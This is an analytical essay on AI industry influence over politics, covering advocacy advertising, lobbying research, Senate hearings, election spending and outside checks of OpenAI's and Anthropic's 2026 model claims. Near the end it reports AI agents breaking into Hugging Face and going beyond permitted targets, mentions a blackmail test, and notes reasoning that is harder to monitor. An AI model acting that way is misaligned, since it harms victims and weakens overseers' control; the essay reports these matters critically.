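In October 2025 Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). That is more than ten times the monthly rate of the Future of Life Institute's programme for creators. By August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million and was starting its data centre campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

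Viewers can't find out who ultimately pays for these advertisements. As a non-profit, Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, although filings by the super PAC Leading the Future show that it gave the group $500,000 by the end of 2025. The super PAC's backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some of Build American AI's advertisements are also misleading about what it wants. One said that "Congress must act now", and others called for a national standard, but the group has never published details of one. Transformer found that the group's template letter to legislators asked them to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

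Its opponents also describe themselves flatteringly. Public First Action presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", though its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which was worth $380 billion at the time.

| Payer | What it bought | Reported cost | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Two sponsored YouTube videos | – | 3.4 million views |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 creators' projects | $100,000 a month (planned) | – |
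| Google and Microsoft | Promotions by creators | $400,000–600,000 per creator | – |
| Build American AI | Sign-up advertisements | $500,000–600,000 | 10–12 million views |

Build American AI paid about five cents per view. A few seconds of an advertisement and a long video by a trusted presenter both count as one view, so Build American AI was not necessarily more efficient than ControlAI, even if ControlAI paid more per view.

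Films about AI are even harder to assess. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI, had 5.8 million views on YouTube by spring 2026. It prominently features Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer whose non-profit, Palisade Research, studies how AI can evade human control. Trailer views don't measure how many people watched the film, and people who choose to watch a documentary about AI risk are likely to be interested already, like the audience at the Harvard talk.

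Nobody has published a measurement of how any of these videos, advertisements or films changed what people know or believe. People entered their details to join Build American AI's list of supporters, which is some evidence of interest, but they may not have understood what they were signing.

Its data centre campaign will be easy to misjudge too, because a later rise or fall in opposition to data centres won't show whether the advertisements caused it. The group could measure their effect by advertising in randomly chosen towns in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin and surveying people both there and in the towns it left out.

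## What lawmakers are told, and what political money buys

Much of what lawmakers hear about AI never reaches the public. Lobbyists talk to them over dinner, witnesses testify at hearings that few people watch, and companies and campaigners send long written submissions to government agencies. Some of these groups also spend money to influence who gets elected. Researchers can read detailed records of hearings and submissions, but private lobbying leaves little more than a spending total, so they have to ask people who have seen it.

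### What insiders say about lobbying

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, report on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, a philanthropic foundation, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them European. They did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. Each expert saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

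| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Steering officials towards certain problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting helpful research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Relying on officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
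| Media capture | Influencing the outlets that officials read | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying official work, such as the writing of standards | 1 |

These are impressions and don't measure effects. A channel that came up in 15 interviews may have changed fewer laws than one that came up in four. Showing people a list also prompts them to name things they might not have thought of, and experts can only describe the lobbying they saw or heard about.

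As examples of agenda setting, experts described companies telling officials that regulation would hand victory to China, or offering their own voluntary safety policies as the model for a law. A former congressional staffer said companies liked to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics: "it feels like you're just losing". As examples of information management, experts mentioned how little OpenAI had published about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models, and companies' habit of publicising examples of responsible use. Both are forms of selective disclosure, like that of the salesman in Milgrom's model.

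Wei and colleagues add, citing press reports, that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, a company's testimony at a public hearing is a poor guide to what it tells lawmakers in private.

Most of the experts who discussed the content of policy feared industry would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation to hurt competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. This counts against Stigler's account of regulation, at least for early 2024, when no rules on general-purpose AI were yet in force in the United States, the UK or the EU. Most of the experts also didn't think industry had captured US policy. A later paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), is much more pessimistic and calls AI companies' influence a growing threat to the rule of law.

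The low score for donations reflects the study's age, since the large AI super PACs didn't exist yet. One expert did mention that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had promised in 2023 to fund candidates who shared its views on technology, which many elected officials took as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

### Six Senate hearings

Hearings are easier to study, since anyone can watch them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings lasted about 15 hours in total and had 21 witnesses, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

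Industry's share of the witnesses ranges from 38% to 62%, depending on who counts as industry. By Leach's list, eight of the 21 witnesses worked only for technology companies, three combined an industry role with academic or research work, and two had left the industry. The higher figure includes all three groups. It overstates how many witnesses spoke for companies, because it counts William Saunders, who had quit OpenAI and came to criticise it. Leach also writes that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, which doesn't match her list.

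Hardly any campaigners for the public appeared. The closest was David Evan Harris, an adviser to the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, while publishers and broadcasters each had a trade association among the witnesses. Senators and their staff choose the witnesses, so the list reflects their preferences as well as who wanted to testify.

Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared:

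- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies must lead, because their AI will carry American values.

Her best evidence concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but made clear that current systems couldn't. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Headlines about Anthropic's blackmail test similarly omitted that the company in the test was fictional.

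Stuart Russell, an academic computer scientist at Berkeley, made the biggest promise when he told the senators that AI able to match human intelligence could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. He had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, so a senator might have taken his estimate as independent confirmation of what the companies were promising.

Leach is less convincing when she argues that senators took these ideas from industry. On inevitability, she quotes both Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally testified at the third. She also quotes a chief executive who warned against the Chinese model of regulation, but Senator Chris Coons had worried about China building its values into AI well before that, at the first hearing. Senators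 may have heard these ideas from industry outside the hearings, or both groups may have picked them up from the news.

She also reads Blumenthal's remark that a pause wasn't "going to happen" as a belief that technology can't be stopped, but he could have been predicting how Congress would vote. He then compared AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, which sounds more like a case for rules than against them.

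Leach holds that AI models copy rather than learn and will never deliver what the companies promise, so she treats optimism about their abilities as a misunderstanding. Readers who think the models are more capable will find fewer misunderstandings in the transcripts. Her method also favoured her findings, because she set out to identify ideas that served industry or drew on old visions of technological progress. She illustrated these ideas with quotations but didn't count how often they came up or have a second person check her coding.

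Fear of AI isn't among her three themes, although the 15 hours of hearings contained plenty of it, and a researcher looking for it could have written a very different paper. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

### What companies and campaigners put in writing

When a US agency plans a rule or wants information, it usually opens a file called a docket and invites anyone to comment. Wagner's theory of information capture, meaning control through the volume and complexity of information, is largely about this process.

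For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected the comments on 40 dockets about AI at ten agencies. They used an AI model to find every source that a comment cited. Because longer comments tend to cite more sources, they then estimated how many each kind of commenter would cite in a comment of the same length and compared the results.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
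|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.3 times | 9.3 |
| Government | 2.2 times | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | 6.7 |
| Business | – | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 2.5 |

Civil society groups submitted comments and cited more than twice as much as companies did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. This doesn't fit the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence until public interest groups give up.

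This weakens the claim of information capture through public comments less than it first appears to. Wagner's theory is about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes differences in volume. In these data, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. So a company that wrote twice as much as a campaign group would cite about as many sources, and the agency's staff would have twice as much of its text to read.

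Citations are also a rough measure of complexity. A developer that spends ten pages explaining how it trains a model may cite nothing, because it is the only source of that information. Tran and colleagues left out supplementary attachments, where someone trying to overwhelm an agency could put a great deal of material.

Companies can also submit a short statement of their own and leave the detailed argument to a trade association they help fund. Trade associations cited laws and legal cases more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government material more than twice as often.

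#### Citing yourself

Many commenters cited their own organisation's work. Tran and colleagues found that 38 organisations, 5% of the total, accounted for 55% of these self-citations. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. If a few organisations are narrowing the evidence that regulators see, they don't all represent the same interests.

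When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, papers that hadn't yet been peer reviewed. The share was 49% for civil society and 39% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, so a few companies could account for most of them. It is also unsurprising, because AI researchers routinely publish preprints and developers need journal publications less than professors do. Peer review would give regulators more confidence in the research, but if they ignored preprints they would miss much of the recent work on frontier models.

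In Tran and colleagues' figures, 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses. This contradicts the paper's statement that businesses referred to their own research more than other commenters did.

They then describe businesses as issue advocates and civil society groups as "honest brokers", Pielke's term for experts who lay out the full range of options. The data can't support this, because the researchers didn't record which policies the comments favoured. A campaign group could cite 50 varied sources and use every one to argue for the same moratorium.

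#### Whether regulators listen

Even a comment full of evidence may not change a rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies mention comments partly to protect their rules in court. Other researchers have found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do, which would be hard to explain if citations were what persuaded regulators.

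Public comments also don't show what companies say in private. Anyone can read them, including journalists, rivals and the company's own staff. A lobbyist can instead use a private meeting to say that a rule would send jobs abroad or that a competitor is reckless.

### When governments ask citizens

Ordinary citizens barely feature in the comments study. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments but excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, at least 80% of which were written by individuals. They also removed mass campaigns, such as two nearly identical letters from an animation artist and the owner of a small business serving the animation industry, both accusing AI companies of taking their work without consent or payment. These exclusions make sense in a study of evidence, but the short letters may be a better guide to what people want.

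*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines three attempts to consult the public about AI. The US asked about open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Colombia asked about a plan for ethical AI, and Australia about making AI safe and responsible.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for | 5 weeks | 9 days | 9 weeks |
| Written responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
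| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) |
| Official follow-up | A report that didn't show how comments had affected it | A final plan six days later, much like the draft | A response that linked concerns to planned measures |

That is about one response per million people in the United States and Colombia, and about 19 per million in Australia. Aaronson and Moreno blame poor publicity and difficult questions. The US agency asked nine questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia's ministry released its draft only two days before the consultation opened and didn't attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Australia also held a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables, with 549 participants in total.

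The researchers conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which set up a temporary group of experts after submissions asked for specialised oversight. Colombia's ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and added relevant contributions, but they had only six days to reconsider the national plan.

A low response rate also doesn't prove that a consultation failed. Even 10,000 responses would be a poor guide to public opinion, because the people who respond aren't typical. A good opinion poll needs only about a thousand people. Consultations are better for finding problems that officials haven't thought of. A single well-informed letter can do that, so what a government does with the comments matters more than how many it gets.

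### Private access in Washington, Brussels and London

Industry seems to have a larger share of private contacts than of public comments. In the United States, businesses sent about 27% of the comments that Tran and colleagues analysed, not counting those from trade associations. But industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite.

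The EU has a similar gap. Industry sent about half of the responses to the AI Act consultation that Goanta and colleagues studied, but 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Wei and colleagues got the 77% figure from an interviewee and trace it to Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. None of these pairs is a strict comparison, since the years and definitions differ, and meeting counts don't show what anyone said.

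One of the European experts described companies lobbying in Brussels for a broad exemption for open-source models in the AI Act, and for a higher threshold of computing power before a model counted as advanced. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who had been known as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from some of the Act's requirements. His earlier criticism might have given his new views extra weight with officials who remembered it.

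There is less evidence from London. Wei and colleagues interviewed only one British expert, who described companies holding workshops for policymakers, where the companies could suggest which of AI's harms were important. Andreessen Horowitz sent evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models in 2023. Wei and colleagues list this evidence among cases where companies warned of regulatory capture in ways that seemed to suit their own interests. Advocacy groups such as ControlAI also have access to the Lords, through allies there.

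OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The total leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, so the whole industry spends much more.

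It also doesn't show what the companies asked for. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight, and some of the largest sums in the 2026 elections went to a candidate who had written an AI safety law.

### Money in elections

AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The center campaigns for stricter rules on political money. The total counts money given, which usually exceeds what a group has spent at any one time, and includes donors who disagree about regulation.

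The two most important super PAC networks are Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future began in August 2025. By June 2026 it had $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, and $100 million tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times. It says it supports regulation but wants Congress, rather than the states, to take the lead. Public First, which wants tighter rules, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future.

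*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that the money wouldn't go towards elections. It isn't clear that this condition applies to every gift. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), an Associated Press article from June, describes the groups backing one candidate as partly funded by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network.

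Even a strict condition on a donation may have little effect on what a group spends on elections. Suppose a group has $10 million from other donors and plans to spend half on elections and half on staff and research. If a company then gives it $5 million that it can't use on elections, the group can spend that money on staff and research and put the whole $10 million into elections, twice what it had planned.

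#### The race for Manhattan

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Sledge found that $21.3 million of this, or 42%, went toward supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and promptly report safety incidents.

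Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, and groups that wanted stricter AI safety rules spent well over twice as much to support him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%.

The race is poor evidence for the Campaign Legal Center's claim that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for", because the side that spent more on AI lost. The result also doesn't show that the attacks worked. Lasher was the favourite, with support from the retiring congressman, the state's governor and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who put at least $10 million behind him. Some people thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him better known. The race was also so close that it would have tied if about one voter in fifty had switched from Lasher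 to Bores, so almost any part of the campaign could have decided it.

Leading the Future may have meant its spending against Bores as a warning to other politicians. He was the only candidate it had opposed at that point, and he said the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI. The cryptocurrency industry had done something similar in 2024, when its super PAC spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Such spending can deter other politicians if they believe it made Brown lose his seat, whether or not it did.

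Lasher, at least, didn't sound intimidated when he told the two AI companies in his victory speech, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". But he had just won, and a legislator with a difficult race ahead might be more careful. Researchers could look for a deterrent effect by checking whether state legislators, especially those in competitive seats, became less willing to sponsor AI bills after June 2026.

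#### What the advertisements told voters

The Los Angeles Times found that both networks' advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI, so voters in most races would have learned almost nothing about it from them. One advertisement praised Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, for "standing up to big pharma" and fighting for local jobs. Another quoted President Trump's praise of Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, though an Anthropic-backed group supported her because of her work on AI regulation. Group names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and American Mission didn't help viewers guess who was paying.

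The Bores race was the main exception, but the advertisements there also explained little. Leading the Future's side attacked Bores's character by citing his old job at the data company Palantir and past support from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. One advertisement included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Bores's supporters praised him for putting "real safeguards" on AI. A voter who saw both sides' advertisements would learn that Bores had written an AI law and had critics, but probably not that the law was mainly about disclosure.

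About $29 million of the primary money was spent on races other than his. If the advertisements in those races mentioned AI as little as the newspaper found, this money bought influence without informing voters about AI. Hoyle's and Maloy's constituents, for example, heard about drug companies and Donald Trump. The candidates would have learned more, because a politician who gets $900,000 of help will usually find out where it came from, and this gave Hoyle and Maloy reason to think about AI.

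Political groups commonly choose whichever message wins the most votes, which is legal. But this makes election spending quite different from the issue advertising and paid videos that these networks and their allies also produce. Those at least discuss AI, though they may give a one-sided account of it. A campaign that avoids the subject can't improve anyone's factual knowledge of AI, or help people connect a policy they want to a reason for wanting it.

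#### After the primaries

Both networks spent much less on congressional races after the primaries. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and the largest network was mostly supporting candidates in safe seats. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

The polls make that explanation plausible, but there are others. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who wins, so it makes sense to spend early. Supporting a candidate who is certain to win is also a cheap way to get goodwill from a future member of Congress. Such support fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying, in which groups help their allies, better than the idea that groups buy undecided lawmakers' votes. It would fit even better if the networks had chosen candidates who already agreed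 with them about AI, as Public First's allies say they did with Maloy.

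## Developers' claims checked against outside evidence

Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's claim by rerunning a test or examining the software bugs a model reportedly found. They did a lot of this checking after two launches in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They confirmed much of what the developers said about both models, but also found misleading comparisons and inflated ratings.

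### A near-perfect score

In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (3 September 2026), OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and claimed that it "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", meaning that it had almost no room left to improve on the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of them, and a model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

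The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, published its own results the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, called the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions so that earlier work isn't lost.

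OpenAI had already argued that the usual harness was unfair to its models. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained that the harness threw away a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI fixed this and a related memory problem, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI noted that its products already use these settings.

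ARC Prize thinks both set-ups are worth reporting. It keeps the standard one so that every company's model plays under the same conditions, and because it believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should succeed under those conditions too.

OpenAI's 99.9% was a real result, and an outsider had confirmed it. The problem was that the table in the announcement put it next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. A footnote said that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness, but not that Sol's score came from a different one.

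| Comparison | Astra | Sol | Astra's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As OpenAI printed it | 99.9% | 7.8% | 13 times |
| Both on the standard harness | 62.7% | 7.8% | 8 times |
| Both with the extra memory | 99.9% | about 22% (estimate) | 4 to 5 times |

The last row is only a rough guide because it assumes that the extra memory would help Sol as much on the official games as it did on the public ones. OpenAI's comparison was unfair, but Astra was still far ahead of Sol on any fair one.

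The unfair comparison still spread widely. The technology news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* told readers that Astra had "reached human parity" on a test OpenAI didn't run, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had welcomed them to "the AGI era". ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

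ARC Prize contributed to the excitement. OpenAI's announcement quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the test, because it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. The 96% result came from the Provider Adapter.

TNW's later headline went too far the other way, because a harness can't solve a puzzle without a capable model. Sol had the same kind of extra memory in OpenAI's July experiment and still scored only 38.3%.

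#### Numbers that changed overnight

OpenAI published the announcement, withdrew it and put it back up about two hours later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that several scores had changed. Some of them later changed back:

| Score | First version | Evening of 3 September | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, false statements (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
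| Sol, false statements (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol, advanced mathematics | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, advanced mathematics | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol, recent software exploits | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

All five scores returned to their original values, so the changes don't look like a successful attempt to inflate them. The change to Sol's score on software exploits made Astra's improvement look smaller. But people who read the announcement that evening, when interest was highest, saw a lower error rate for Astra and a lower mathematics score for its main rival.

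OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points from run to run and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, agreed that late changes are normal but wanted companies to say what they had changed. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores, a practice called "benchmaxxing".

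They also complained that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of questions in the test of false statements. Without it, readers can't judge whether a fall from 4.2% to 2% is likely to be luck. It could easily be luck on a test of 200 questions, where errors would fall from about eight to four, but that would be very unlikely on a test of 2,000, where they would fall from 84 to 40.

OpenAI also says it reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels with the Provider Adapter and got scores from 96.7% to 99.9%. The draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the result at the highest level. The published figure, 99.9%, matches the best of the six results, which came at a lower level. The difference is trivial here, but choosing the best of several runs could mislead readers more on a test where scores vary widely.

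OpenAI's own table also gave readers reason to doubt its claim that Astra was the world's most intelligent model. Astra scored 61.2 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, while Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Astra was also behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these results, but they are much harder to find than the claim at the top of the page.

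#### Who pays for the test?

An outside test isn't always independent of the developer. FrontierMath is an advanced mathematics benchmark created by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI used it in December 2024 to promote its o3 model, which scored about 25% when earlier models had scored less than 2%. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and apparently told Epoch not to reveal this until the day of the o3 announcement. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark didn't know about OpenAI's funding.

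Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of hacking ability, and then cited both as evidence that Mythos Preview was the strongest model. OpenAI later used the same tests to promote Astra, so at least one competitor considers them worth using.

### What Mythos could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" (flaws an attacker could exploit) in important software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous for general release. It gave access to a group of large technology companies and other organisations so they could fix their software first, and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

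The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tested the model. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

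AISI tested Mythos on simulated networks that had no active defenders, and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. It also gave Mythos network access and told it to attack. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in April. With so few attempts, that increase could be chance. The new version also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. In the same report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation as often as Mythos had in April, so any advantage Anthropic had was brief.

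Outsiders disagree about how surprising these advances were. AISI found that both models had clearly exceeded its earlier estimates of the rate of progress, but it wasn't sure whether this marked a new trend. A witness for the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, testified that today's cyber capabilities follow a longstanding trend and aren't an unexpected jump. This account is less dramatic than Anthropic's when it launched Project Glasswing.

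#### Counting the bugs

AISI's tests show that Mythos can attack weak networks, but not whether it found thousands of serious flaws in real software. Anthropic published more evidence on that in an update to *Project Glasswing* on 22 May, well within its 90 days. Mythos had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Security researchers, nearly all of them from six outside firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be valid and 62.4% to be as severe as Mythos had rated them.

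Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings and estimated that nearly 3,900 would turn out to be serious. On this evidence, "thousands" was probably right. But people had confirmed only 1,094 as serious, and Anthropic didn't say how it chose which findings to check first. If it started with the most convincing ones, the estimate is too high.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the company's totals for the same day, which were 1,596 vulnerabilities of all severities disclosed to the software's maintainers and 97 known to be fixed. Anthropic said few had been fixed because many reports were recent, volunteer maintainers were overloaded, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

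Nearly five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), written for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. He found 202 fixed findings and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn, which he thought cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that over 91% of its findings were genuine.

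The comparison doesn't show that, because maintainers hadn't yet confirmed a fix for most of the 2,736 findings in the ledger. Withdrawn findings made up 9% of the total, about the share expected if Anthropic's claim is true, but that share could grow as maintainers review the rest.

Garrity's finding about severity is more useful. Where the ledger gave both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. So maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings, a little less than the 62.4% in Anthropic's May update. If 56% of the original 6,202 were serious, that would still be about 3,500. Anthropic's claim still holds, but readers should be wary of any count that relies on the model's own ratings.

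He also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws, more than twice as many as its ledger.

#### One maintainer's experience

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026), he emphasised that the AI model Mythos had found only one vulnerability in curl. It had reported five, but three were false alarms and another was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype about the model had been mainly marketing.

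In November Stenberg's team received 45 more reports from an Anthropic scanning service, which may use a different model. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he confirmed only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were real bugs that didn't threaten security. He considered the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". His project had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

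The two sides may disagree less than it seems. About 91% of the November reports described a real problem, and the scanner had rated all but one of the 45 as low severity. Programmers have also been examining curl for decades, so it probably has fewer serious flaws left to find than most software. By contrast, Anthropic says Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

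Security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos was better than Anthropic's previous model, but they are a weak test of his claim because the two models examined different versions of the browser. GPT-5.5's result in AISI's simulation fits his view better.

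Schneier also objected that Anthropic kept the details secret and expected people to trust it. Some secrecy is justified because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, and the software industry normally waits about 90 days before publishing details. Anthropic partly addressed the objection by publishing cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from the text of each secret report. When it later releases a report, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. But the hashes can't show in advance that a flaw is real or serious.

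### Who finds out about accidents first

Outsiders can check a developer's account of an incident only once they know it happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The public did not get an outside account of what the agents had done until METR and Redwood Research reported on the incident on 26 August, nearly six weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure.

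An incident involving Australia's Medicare portal happened in June, but the country's government did not learn of it until 10 September.

The Hugging Face case is worrying because timely disclosure depended on the victim, not because of concealment. The victim had already gone public by the time OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI couldn't have warned anyone first. If the victim had been less alert or had preferred to keep quiet, the public might have learned about it much later.

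By September OpenAI was using the breach to show how much its models had improved. In its announcement of Astra, it described a new test based on the incident, which checked whether a model would go beyond its permitted target when given a difficult or impossible task. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself and didn't say in the announcement how many times it ran it.

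In the same announcement, the company admitted that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. It would probably have left that out if it had only wanted to reassure people.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics think developers warn about their own products because it is good for business. They disagree about how it helps.

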